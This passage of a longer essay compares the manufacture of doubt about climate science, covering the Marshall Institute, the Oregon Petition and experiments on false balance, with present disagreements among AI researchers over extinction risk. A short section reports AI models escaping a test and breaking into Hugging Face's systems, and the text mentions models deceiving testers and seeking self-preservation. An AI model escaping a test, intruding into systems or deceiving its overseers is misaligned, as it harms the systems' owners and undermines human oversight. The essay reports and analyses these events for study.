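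Larger studies give a propagandist fewer misleading results to choose from. About 13 per cent of studies with 100 patients point the wrong way, compared with fewer than one in a thousand studies with 1,000 patients. Adding scientists doesn't help if policy makers still listen to the same number, because it gives the propagandist more misleading results to choose from. A propagandist can also succeed using only sound results. The tobacco industry supported Wilhelm Hueper, who showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer, because his work drew attention to a cause other than cigarettes.

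The model of selective sharing fits some of what the Marshall Institute did. The founders reproduced one of Hansen's three temperature curves, and the article in the Oregon Petition's envelope relied on ten-year cooling trends when longer records were available. The model doesn't fit the sunspot curve, which the founders calculated themselves. Its policy makers are also more naive than real ones, since they never suspect that anyone is filtering what they see. Weatherall and colleagues acknowledge that a model can show that selective sharing could work, but not that it delayed tobacco regulation.

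### Equal time

Weatherall and colleagues then replaced the propagandist in their model with a well-meaning journalist, who gave the policy makers one result supporting each side in every round. The policy makers still moved towards the truth, but much more slowly. With ten patients per study, such a pair of results contains only about a quarter as much evidence as two studies picked at random.

American broadcasters worked under a similar rule, the Fairness Doctrine, until 1987. The institute's board cited it to public television managers when asking for airtime as representatives of one side, regardless of how many physicists were on that side. It is unclear how many managers agreed.

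Reporters balanced their stories on global warming out of professional habit, not because of the doctrine, which had never applied to newspapers and ended two years before the institute took up the subject. In 2004 Maxwell and Jules Boykoff published a study of 636 articles on global warming that four leading American newspapers had printed between 1988 and 2002. About 53 per cent gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes, and another 35 per cent presented both but stressed the human contribution.

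These figures became the standard evidence of false balance, meaning reporting that gives two sides equal room when expert opinion heavily favours one. They are weaker evidence for the early years, because in 1990 the IPCC did not yet attribute the warming to people. The criticism is much stronger for articles written after the IPCC's 1995 report. Counting articles also doesn't measure what readers believed.

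Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap found a similar pattern in Congress when they counted witnesses at hearings on climate change during the 1990s. Sceptics reached rough parity with prominent mainstream scientists after the Republicans won control in the 1994 elections. A committee's majority chooses most of its witnesses, and the majority changed in 1995 without any sudden shift in scientific opinion. The politicians seem to have looked for experts who agreed with them, which makes it harder to argue that the experts had changed the politicians' minds.

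### Two quotations beside a full count

If false balance misleads people by hiding how many experts hold each view, journalists could fix it by printing the numbers. Koehler (2016) tested whether that would be enough in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* He showed Americans how many critics had given a film good, mixed or bad reviews, and asked them to estimate its overall score on a website. Some participants also saw a line from the most favourable review and a line from the least favourable one, with labels explaining how he had picked them.

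The participants who saw the two quotations were worse at telling widely praised films from mediocre ones. In the last of three versions, with about 300 participants, Koehler had them rate each quotation so that they would read it. Their average estimate for the good films was 84 out of 100, against 89 among people who saw only the count. For the mediocre films, it was 54 in both groups. The groups' ability to tell the films apart differed by 0.59 standard deviations in this version, but by only about 0.3 in the two versions that didn't require anyone to read the quotations.

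Koehler then ran a version with 402 people, using the views of a real panel of economists. On one question, 93 per cent of the panel agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars, and 2 per cent disagreed. Everyone saw the percentages, but some also read a comment from each side. The comments made the economists seem more divided on the two questions where they largely agreed, but made little difference on the two where they were divided. They also made people less inclined to think that the economists agreed enough to guide government policy. The effects were small, accounting for about 2 or 3 per cent of the variation in people's answers.

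A perfectly rational reader would have ignored the comments when judging how much the panel agreed, because the count already included the economists who wrote them. The participants may not have allowed for how Koehler chose the comments. He also suggests that two opposing comments may lead people to picture two camps and move towards a middle position, or that any conflict makes them less certain. His experiments could not separate these explanations. He used films and economic questions on which few people had strong feelings, so the results may not apply to climate change.

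Earlier experiments with news stories had mixed results. Graham Dixon, Christopher Clarke and their colleagues found that people who read balanced articles about vaccines and autism overestimated how divided experts were. In a similar experiment on climate change, Julia Corbett and Jessica Durfee found that quoting a dissenting scientist had no reliable effect, but mentioning studies with opposite results did.

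The BBC's governing body and the American network NPR have both advised their journalists to say where the weight of the evidence lies. Koehler's results suggest that this reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting* describes more encouraging experiments, in which people gave less weight to a climate denier after reading a statement that stressed the expert consensus.

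### The Oregon Petition as an experiment

Psychologists have tested the petition itself. In *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2017) first showed six common claims to a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. Respondents rated the claim that scientists had no consensus as the most familiar and the most convincing. The researchers then recruited 2,167 people online, randomly assigned them to six groups, and asked them before and after the test what percentage of climate scientists agreed that humans were changing the climate.

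| What participants saw | Estimate before (%) | Estimate after (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word puzzle | 72.2 | 72.5 | +0.4 |
| A pie chart showing 97 per cent agreement | 70.6 | 90.3 | +19.7 |
| The petition | 72.0 | 63.1 | −9.0 |
| The chart, then the petition | 73.5 | 73.0 | −0.5 |
| The chart, a short warning, then the petition | 73.3 | 79.8 | +6.5 |
| The chart, a long warning, then the petition | 71.2 | 83.9 | +12.7 |

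The petition lowered the estimate by nine points when shown alone, and cancelled the chart's gain of about twenty points when shown after it. Yet the two messages don't contradict each other, because the chart was about climate scientists and the petition was open to anyone with a science degree. The participants seem to have reacted to the large number of signatures without considering how many people were eligible to sign.

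The short warning told people that politically motivated groups use misleading tactics to suggest that scientists disagree. The long one added facts about the petition, such as its fake signatures and how few signers had a background in climate science. The short warning preserved about a third of the chart's effect, and the long one about two-thirds. The researchers compare the warnings to vaccination, because they give people a weakened form of an argument before the real one. But the warnings also repeated that climate scientists agreed, so some of the benefit may have come from hearing the main message twice.

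Van der Linden and colleagues removed everything that identified the petition's source, so participants didn't see Seitz's titles. The experiment therefore shows that a list of names can do damage without titles like his, but not how much such titles would add.

Aklin and Urpelainen (2014), in *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, ran a survey experiment and concluded that even modest dissent reduces support for environmental policy. Logemann, Rode and colleagues (2025), in *The gateway (mis)belief model*, say the experiment compared 98 per cent agreement with 80 per cent. One dissenter in five is modest compared with an even split, but it is far more than surveys of climate specialists usually find, so the experiment doesn't show that the real level of dissent would reduce support. A rival body may still have this effect if it leads people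 to think that 20 per cent of specialists dissent when only 3 per cent do.

Logemann and colleagues also reanalysed two older experiments to see whether the petition had changed people's views on policy. In the larger one, participants who saw the petition estimated scientific agreement at 63 per cent, against 72 per cent for those who did not. Their support for action on climate change averaged 5.24 on a seven-point scale, against 5.44, a gap of about an eighth of a standard deviation. These 755 people were the word-puzzle and petition groups in the table above, so the difference in their estimates of agreement is not new evidence. The result on policy support is new, but Logemann and colleagues had not registered their analysis in advance.

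The other experiment had only 207 participants, who had all seen the 97 per cent chart a week earlier. The petition lowered their estimate of agreement from 90 to 83 per cent but had no clear effect on their support for action. Both samples leaned left, so neither provides much evidence about conservatives.

Prior beliefs probably matter. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* describes another test of the petition, on 392 Americans, using text copied word for word from its website. According to the 2025 paper *Gender and ideological orientation moderate the influence of climate misinformation*, that test found that false claims about the consensus made strong believers in free markets less accepting of climate change and people with little faith in markets more accepting. The 2025 paper also reports that messages fostering doubt have, on average, changed attitudes more than messages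 promoting belief. Logemann and colleagues suspect that the opposite may be true of messages about the consensus, because people who are already concerned may be hard to unsettle. More direct comparisons are needed.

### Do people notice who is dissenting?

The institute's critics often pointed out that Seitz was not a climate scientist and that companies with an interest in the outcome had paid him or his institute. Van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, tested whether readers care about expertise and vested interests. They wrote 16 short news articles in which one scientist made a claim and another called it debatable. They varied whether the second scientist worked in the relevant field and whether he or she had a vested interest. For example, a critic of a weight-loss finding might work for a university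 or for a company that makes weight-loss pills.

Three groups of 105 to 110 people read the articles: Australian psychology students, people recruited online, and members of the Australian public. All three trusted the original scientist more when the critic came from another field. Among the students, the only group for which a figure is at hand, the difference was 0.39 standard deviations. The students also considered vested interests somewhat, but the other two groups largely ignored them.

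If this holds more widely, a reporter would have protected readers better by describing Seitz as a solid-state physicist than by mentioning Exxon's donations. His usual title, past president of the National Academy of Sciences, indicated neither his field nor the donations. Van Antwerpen and colleagues gave both scientists in each article the same rank, so they did not test whether a very eminent outsider can outweigh an ordinary specialist. The articles also covered uncontroversial subjects, and readers may pay more attention to funding in a political dispute.

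### From believing in a consensus to supporting a policy

*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), the largest test of consensus messages so far, surveyed 10,527 people online. Beforehand, 72 per cent of them underestimated how many climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening, and the average estimate was 12 points below the true figure of 97 per cent. Some participants then read a message giving the true figure.

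| Outcome | Effect of the message (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Estimate of scientific agreement | 0.47 |
| Belief that humans cause climate change | 0.10 |
| Belief that the climate is changing | 0.06 |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 |

An effect of 0.47 means that the average person who read the message gave a higher estimate than about 68 per cent of those who did not. With an effect of 0.02, the figure is 51 per cent, which is practically no difference. The researchers also tried adding that 88 per cent of climate scientists call the problem a crisis, but this didn't increase support either.

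Some psychologists call perceived consensus a "gateway" belief. They think people first change their minds about what scientists think, then about the climate, and finally about policy. The numbers in the table roughly match this account if only a fifth of each change carries over to the next stage. A change of 0.47 in perceived consensus would then lead to a change of 0.09 in beliefs about the climate and 0.02 in support for policy. So perceived consensus could be a gateway belief even if a single message about it has almost no effect on policy support.

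Others doubt that it is real. *The “Gateway Belief” illusion* reanalyses an early experiment by the theory's supporters. It cites research by Toby Bolsen and James Druckman in which consensus messages did not affect support for climate policy and backfired among politically sophisticated Republicans. The supporters answered with *The Gateway Belief Model*, a replication with 6,301 Americans, and reported that it confirmed the chain. The fear of a backlash now looks exaggerated. In the study by Većkalov and colleagues, people on the right corrected their estimates slightly more than people on the left, probably because they started further from the truth. The weak effect on support for policy is a more serious problem for the theory.

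This also weakens the case for blaming the institute for public inaction. If telling people about the consensus hardly changes their support for policy, hiding it may not change much either. The experiments can't settle this, because participants saw one message for a few minutes, while Americans heard about disagreement among scientists for more than twenty years. A small effect might have accumulated over that time, or faded between news stories.

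### Did the institute change any outcome?

People can underestimate a consensus even if nobody misleads them. The listener at the start of this section put agreement at 50 per cent before she heard anyone, and a person with only a vague idea of the true figure will usually guess well below 97. Većkalov and colleagues found the largest underestimate in their Chinese sample, at 21 points. The share of people who underestimated the consensus was smallest in the American sample, at 57.5 per cent, although the institute and its allies had been most active in the United States. The participants were volunteers rather than representative samples, so the ranking of countries may be wrong. But the gap between scientists and the public can't simply be treated as a measure of what the institute achieved.

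Party politics better explains the American divide. Robert Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins combined 74 opinion surveys from 2002 to 2010 and concluded in 2012 that public concern about climate change depended heavily on what political leaders said and did, and that new scientific information had little effect. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula have since argued that many Republicans became sceptical in reaction to Democratic politicians, who appeared in the news far more often than organised sceptics did.

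But the effects of party leaders and rival experts partly overlap, because a politician who rejects a scientific finding looks more reasonable when a scientist supports him. The institute gave Sununu and Inhofe this kind of support, and it directed much of its work at officials and legislators. Experiments on the general public can't measure its influence on those officials and legislators, and researchers could not have randomly chosen which White House staff heard Nierenberg.

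Historians therefore have to ask what would have happened without the institute, and in most of its disputes other causes were strong enough to produce the same result. Weatherall and colleagues argue that tobacco regulation might have come slowly even without a campaign of doubt, because smoking was so common, even among doctors and legislators, and the companies gave so much money to politicians. The politics of fossil fuels was similar. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. The Oregon Petition can't have caused that vote because it went out the following year, and the senators' reasons were economic and diplomatic.

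The institute's influence on decisions is no easier to show in the other cases. Congress never paid for the early deployment of SDI that the institute wanted, and Seitz's attack on the IPCC did not stop the American delegation from backing binding targets weeks later. The best evidence of influence is the 1989 White House briefing, because it reached the right officials while they were still arguing over climate policy, and the treaty Bush signed in 1992 had no binding limits. But Sununu was already sceptical, and Jastrow, who claimed credit for the institute, was not a neutral witness. Stronger evidence would be a memo or diary in which an undecided official gave the report as the reason for his decision.

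## Are AI researchers divided in the way climate scientists were said to be?

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science, for their work on the neural networks behind modern artificial intelligence (AI). They now disagree in public about whether AI could cause human extinction. In September 2026 the BBC asked Hinton how likely AI was to kill everyone within ten years. He said 10 per cent didn't seem "an unreasonable estimate" and that nobody knew how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). Bengio has compared the present course of AI development to Russian roulette. LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has "zero concerns" about extinction and thinks Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and has called for slower development,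 is "deluded", as Forlini reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026).

Jastrow described the outsider's problem in 1984, when he had to judge between two groups of equally distinguished experts. Whether the AI dispute also resembles the one over climate depends on what the researchers disagree about and how many are on each side.

### From today's systems to policy

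In July 2026 OpenAI's models got out of a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Apocalypse vs acceleration*, in the Financial Express, reports that Anthropic, Meta and Google later disclosed breaches of their own. People have since argued about what the breaches mean. Bengio wrote on 11 September that AI systems already had the hacking skills and persuasiveness to do serious harm, and could plan over days or weeks. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, blamed weak security around the tests and saw no sign of an inner drive towards autonomy. *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？*, an article by 董 on a Chinese financial news site, reports both views. They are compatible, because a breakout requires both weak security and a model able to exploit it.

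AI researchers disagree even about what they have already built. In early October the publication Cybernews asked 103 of them whether artificial general intelligence existed, meaning a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22 per cent said it did, 24 per cent expected it within two years, and 4 per cent thought it impossible, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The sample was small, and people could qualify by contributing to a preprint. Still, the climate dispute had nothing quite like this, since even the institute's founders accepted in 1989 that the earth had warmed by half a degree.

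Researchers disagree further in their predictions about future systems. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that language models reason unreliably and that making them bigger won't fix this. LeCun thinks such models can't reach human-level intelligence, and he has founded a company, AMI Labs, to pursue a different design. In the Cybernews survey, 52 per cent of respondents thought general intelligence would require a fundamental breakthrough.

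In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI may become as important as electricity. But they expect the change to take decades, even if new models are impressive, because companies, hospitals and regulators adopt new tools slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also deny that a more capable system automatically gains power over people.

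People who expect faster change point to a feedback loop inside AI laboratories, where it matters less that hospitals are slow to adopt AI. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) describes how AI systems could take over AI research and build better systems, which would speed up the research again. Hinton and Bengio wrote a paper on such an intelligence explosion in September 2026 with, among others, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

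A simple sum shows what has to be true for the loop to run away. Suppose that the first doubling of AI's ability takes one year and that each later doubling takes r times as long as the one before. If r is less than 1, all the doublings together take

1 + r + r² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − r) years

Suppose AI ability takes a year to double the first time, and each later doubling takes r times as long as the one before. If r is 0.8, all the later doublings fit within five years of the start, so ability rises faster and faster until it reaches some physical limit. If r is 1.25, the tenth doubling alone takes about seven and a half years. The dispute is largely about whether better AI speeds up research more than the remaining problems slow it down, and whether experiments and computer chips limit the pace anyway. Nobody has measured r for a fully automated laboratory.

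Researchers' opinions about AI's capability are a poor guide to their opinions about policy. Marcus doubts that language models will become very intelligent, yet in 2023 he signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the largest models. LeCun shares many of Marcus's doubts but considers "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger, according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient than restrict who may build AI. On the other side, the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July 2026, and Pachocki has asked companies to slow down voluntarily until they share safety standards.

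### What 1,580 researchers answered

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It announced its fourth survey in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The details here come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business paper Portfolio. In December 2024 the project wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at six leading venues. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 per cent, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. It published the results in September 2026, when the answers were 21 months old.

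In the most quoted question, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3 per cent. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent at 25 per cent or more.

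People who quote the number tend to mention only extinction, though the question also covered a future in which people survive but no longer decide anything. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small group that has long warned about AI, told TVW that the median researcher sees roughly a 10 per cent chance that "this technology kills us all if we keep building it". Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts how headline writers did the same with the previous round of the survey. Some respondents may have been thinking mostly of the future in which people survive, and nobody can tell from the answers how many.

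The dates also depend heavily on how the question is worded. Respondents gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when asked when every occupation could be fully automated, they gave 2098. The researchers could not fully explain the 56-year gap. The answer to the first question has also moved 19 years earlier since 2016, when respondents gave 2061.

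A 10 per cent response rate leaves room for bias. Most groups of researchers replied at similar rates in the previous round, but that doesn't show whether worried people were more likely to answer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of a bias towards people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Researchers at the leading companies were probably under-represented because those companies now publish less. Still, the survey is much better evidence than a list of signatures like the Oregon Petition.

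In another survey, more than 4,000 researchers described their main worry about AI in their own words, and only 3 per cent named a threat to human existence. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* calls this "a clear corrective to the media hype". Malicious use came first, at 11 per cent. The two surveys can both be right, because someone can put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent and still worry more about fake videos, which are certain to exist. AI Impacts found the same ranking among its own respondents, of whom 83 per cent had substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading false information and 46 per cent about powerful AI with badly set goals.

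AI researchers are almost evenly split on how fast AI should develop. When AI Impacts asked what global pace of development would make respondents most optimistic, 34 per cent chose a faster pace, 29 per cent the current one and 34 per cent a slower one. But 72 per cent wanted more research on AI safety, so people who disagree about pace can agree on that.

### Forecasts that someone can check

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of computer scientists, economists and other specialists, and compares their answers with those of the public and of "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events. In the spring of 2026 it asked all three groups when an AI system would succeed 80 per cent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median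 answers of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

The experts' own short-term forecast implies an earlier date. They expected the best system to manage tasks of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours on 20 April. That means doubling about every seven months, and at that rate systems would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. The median expert therefore either expected progress to slow soon afterwards or was less consistent over long periods. These forecasts can be checked within a few years, unlike estimates of extinction.

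The panel has had trouble with wording too. Its 2025 report gave 23 per cent as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. According to a reader's comments under *Introducing LEAP*, the experts had instead predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that rapid progress had occurred. An expert who was certain that 23 per cent of the panel would say so would have given the same answer. The institute corrected the report.

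### Why the experts differ

A catastrophe requires several things to go wrong, so modest differences between researchers' estimates at each step multiply. Suppose that one researcher puts the chance of superhuman AI this century at 50 per cent, the chance that it would then have harmful goals at 20 per cent, and the chance that people would then fail to contain it at 10 per cent. Her overall estimate is 1 per cent, while a colleague who answers 90, 60 and 60 gets 32 per cent. In this invented example, the two differ by a factor of six at most on any one step, but by a factor of more than thirty overall. Soot calculations for nuclear winter diverged in the same way.

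Severin Field asked 111 AI experts about their reasoning. The group that saw AI as an uncontrollable agent took existential risk far more seriously than the group that saw it as a controllable tool. Only 21 per cent of the experts had heard of "instrumental convergence", the theory that a system with almost any goal will try to preserve itself and gather resources because doing so helps it reach that goal. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), an anonymous blog post, concludes that the least worried experts haven't engaged with safety theory.

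This looks like the pattern in climate science, where specialists were surer than other earth scientists. But the fear may come first, because people who already fear AI have more reason to read about safety theory. Philosophers of religion believe in God far more often than other philosophers do, and few people take that as evidence for God. Climate specialists usually measured or modelled the climate, whereas safety theory consisted for years mainly of arguments about machines that didn't exist, and it attracted people who found those arguments convincing. That has begun to change as researchers run experiments on real models.

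Habit also plays a part. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) explains that university researchers became wary of speculation after the "AI winters", periods when the field had a bad reputation for promising too much. It says this caution now has less basis, because it is very hard to name a concrete task that researchers are sure AI won't manage soon. Some of the author's colleagues readily agree that AI will surpass people at every mental task, but carry on with their lives as before.

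### Four disputes side by side

| | SDI, 1985 | Nuclear winter, 1985 | Climate, after 1995 | AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured core of fact | Orbits and optics, but no working weapon | How soot blocks light, but not how much would rise | Temperatures, greenhouse gases, the pattern of warming | Test scores and breaches, but no superhuman system |
| Share of dissenters | A minority of scientists, according to Oreskes | No count | 3 to 10 per cent of active specialists in later surveys | No majority to dissent from: 51 per cent put the risk at 10 per cent or more |
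| Do dissenters publish in the field? | Yes, from the weapons laboratories | Modellers did; the fiercest critics mostly didn't | A few | Yes, on both sides |
| Is it a forecast? | Yes, about an unbuilt system | Yes, about a war | The cause of warming is not; the future harm is | Almost entirely |
| Side with the commercial interest | Supporters of the shield | Little on either side | Doubters | Both |
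| Accepted adjudicator | None | Academies and scientific unions, in part | The IPCC and national academies | None yet |

AI differs most from climate in the share of dissenters. Two climate specialists drawn at random would seldom disagree about the cause of warming. Draw two of AI Impacts' respondents, and the chance that they fall on different sides of the 10 per cent line is

2 × 0.51 × 0.49 = 0.50

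A producer who books one worried and one unworried researcher is therefore giving a fair sample, but booking the extremes gives a false picture. LeCun puts the chance of catastrophe at zero and MIRI considers it nearly certain. Both views are far from the median, and a viewer who hears only those two will not learn that a large part of the field thinks catastrophe is unlikely but possible.

AI researchers' estimates of the probability of disaster vary so widely because they depend on forecasting. Fingerprinting let climate scientists settle the cause of the warming without waiting for 2100, but nobody can look for the fingerprint of a disaster that would happen only once. AI researchers can measure what leads up to it, such as whether models deceive their testers, but they have no accepted equation for calculating the probability of disaster from such behaviour.

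Financial interests are harder to use as a clue to whom to trust than they were with Exxon. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, calls predictions of an apocalypse "complete nonsense". Amodei, whose company sells AI, warns about its dangers, though some sceptics suspect that companies like his would gain from regulation that burdens smaller competitors. LeCun has a company with a rival design, and Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely. A reader who discounts everyone with a stake would have few experts left, most of them in universities.

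The closest thing AI research has to the IPCC is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which Bengio chairs. It records that experts disagree about how far and how fast AI will improve in specialised fields by 2030, and about how unpredictable sudden jumps in ability are. A fair account of these disagreements is useful, but it doesn't settle them. The report is also only in its second edition, and Bengio is one of the best-known people worried about AI's risks. Other researchers have polled experts in several rounds. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks for the next five years and wrote down their reasons. This makes their reasoning easier to inspect, but it doesn't give anyone the authority to decide who is right.

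### Who are the contrarians?

Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, made the comparison with climate early, in *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018). He warned that companies might promote doubt about the dangers of AI, as the tobacco and fossil fuel industries had done with the dangers of their own products. He thought most of the doubt at the time was honest. Some of what politicians now say fits his warning. Donald Trump dismisses fears of rogue AI as a hoax, and Financial Express likens this to his views on climate change.

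Marcus, Narayanan and Kapoor reject a forecast on which their colleagues are split, so the contrarian label doesn't fit them well. Climate contrarians after 1995 rejected a finding that most specialists accepted and that data supported more strongly every year. Putting the chance of catastrophe at zero is harder to defend, because at least half of the researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey put it higher.

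Others reverse the comparison and say the warnings are the speculative side. Responsible AI UK calls extinction a "speculative scenario". Margaret Mitchell, who once led Google's AI ethics team, complained in 2023 that Hinton was skipping over discrimination and hate speech "to worry about something farther off", according to TRT World's *Scientists warn of AI dangers but disagree on solutions*. Narayanan and Kapoor gave the most careful version of the argument in 2024. They wrote that estimating a probability requires either past cases to count or a theory to calculate from, as astronomers have for asteroids. They argued that AI extinction offers neither, so the percentages given for it are opinions expressed as numbers.

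That is a good reason not to base a law on the difference between 5 and 10 per cent, and Hinton more or less concedes this. But treating it as a reason for calm is a mistake, because it counts just as much against a confident estimate of zero. Teller made the same mistake about nuclear winter. A warning can also go beyond the evidence and still be right, as Hansen's did in 1988.

McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, describes a range of competing voices and ideologies rather than two sides. Bengio says the timing differs, because climate change left decades to respond and AI may not. MIRI is also an imperfect match for the Marshall Institute. It was a rival expert body, and for years it was the small group of outsiders contradicting an established field, but it did so to raise an alarm. In that respect it was closer to Kendall's UCS in 1972.

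### How the public hears the split

No one seems to have run an experiment that shows some people the full spread of researchers' estimates and others a quotation from Hinton beside one from LeCun. Koehler's work on economists suggests that the quotations would mislead people little, because opposing comments hardly misled his participants when the economists really were divided.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi have come closer to testing the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. In 2025 they reported three experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read about existential risk became more worried about it, but no less worried about bias, misinformation or jobs. Throughout, participants were more concerned about these immediate harms than about existential risk. The experiments tested only brief exposure to short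 texts, and months of headlines could have a different effect.

The public may not need much persuading that AI is dangerous. Dima (2026), in *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie*, reports that in a poll for Politico in six Western countries, more than half of respondents in each country saw at least a moderate risk that AI would "destroy humanity". Support for suspending further development ranged from 45 per cent in Germany to 51 per cent in Britain. Respondents mostly took the researchers' warnings to be genuine.

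Before a public event at Harvard, audience members answered a version of AI Impacts' question about the chance of extinction or disempowerment. Their average answer was 50.5 per cent, compared with 16.2 per cent among the researchers surveyed in 2023, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). People who attend such an event are hardly typical, and the two questions differed slightly. But experts were also more hopeful than the wider public in a 2025 Pew survey, in which 56 per cent of AI experts and 17 per cent of American adults expected AI to be good for the country over the next twenty years.

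Most people underestimated how many scientists agreed about climate change, and doubt helped those who wanted to do nothing. Much of the public already favours a pause in AI, while only about a third of researchers hold views close to supporting one. Hearing that the experts are divided might calm some people and give others a reason to want a stop until the experts have worked it out.

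## What could divided AI researchers do differently?

AI has no close equivalent of the Marshall Institute, meaning a standing organisation of eminent researchers that exists to rebut other researchers' warnings and gives reporters and officials a second opinion. So far the researchers who reject the warnings have mostly spoken as individuals. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of experts in signing a statement about the "risk of extinction" from AI, and critics answered in interviews and posts. VentureBeat's *AI experts challenge ‘doomer’ narrative, including ‘extinction risk’ claims* quotes Sara Hooker, head of the research nonprofit Cohere for AI, as saying the subject had been a "fringe topic" at a machine-learning conference earlier that month.

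The nearest thing to a Marshall Institute in AI is STABL, a nonprofit that Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan announced in November 2026. They complain in AI as Normal Technology's *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the people who study self-improving AI mostly share contested assumptions, and they want researchers with other expectations to test them. To that extent STABL is a rival expert body. But its founders expect AI to transform society, and they offer to work with people who disagree with them. They also plan to test regularly whether AI agents can do open-ended research. In the first round, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. If reviewers start accepting them, STABL will have published evidence against its founders' doubts.

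Standing organisations are easier to find among researchers who are worried about AI. Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025. LawZero (2025) says he did so in response to evidence that leading models were developing dangerous behaviour, including deception. It mainly does technical research on safer designs, though Bengio's name gives it some of the authority that Seitz's gave the Marshall Institute. The Anthropic Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, is part of Anthropic. Help Net Security's *Anthropic forms institute to study long-term AI risks facing society* (2026) reports that the institute promises to share candidly what only the builders of AI can see, but outsiders can't easily check whether it does.

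### Election money and research money

The organised campaign against AI regulation works mostly through elections. Fortune (2025) reported that Leading the Future, a political committee, started in August 2025 with $100 million and the backing of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that the committee and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April 2026. A rival network, Public First, campaigns for stricter rules. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives these figures for the congressional elections of November 2026.

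| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Backers include | Marc Andreessen and other technology investors | Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

The success rates are weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. In its best-known fight, it spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law. Bores lost, although Public First spent $15 million supporting him.

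Neither committee resembles the Marshall Institute much, because both ask voters to choose a candidate, which doesn't require trusting a scientist's reputation. Leading the Future's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, comes closer. It campaigns on the issue itself, presents its cause as popular and does not have to disclose its donors, according to Citation Needed, a project that tracks political spending. It would resemble the institute much more closely if it published technical reports by well-known computer scientists.

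Technology money also pays for university research. McKay reported in *Databricks Co-founder Launches Laude Institute, Stakes His Own $100 Million* that Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, put $100 million of his own money into the Laude Institute, whose first grant gives a new laboratory at Berkeley $3 million a year. The grant pays for computer science, not rebuttals, but researchers may still hesitate to offend a donor. A Stanford laboratory addresses this problem by publishing a list of its funders, who include Microsoft Research. It accepts only donations that preserve its independence, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Funders*, though readers can check only the list and have to trust the laboratory on the rest.

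### Did donors build the safety movement?

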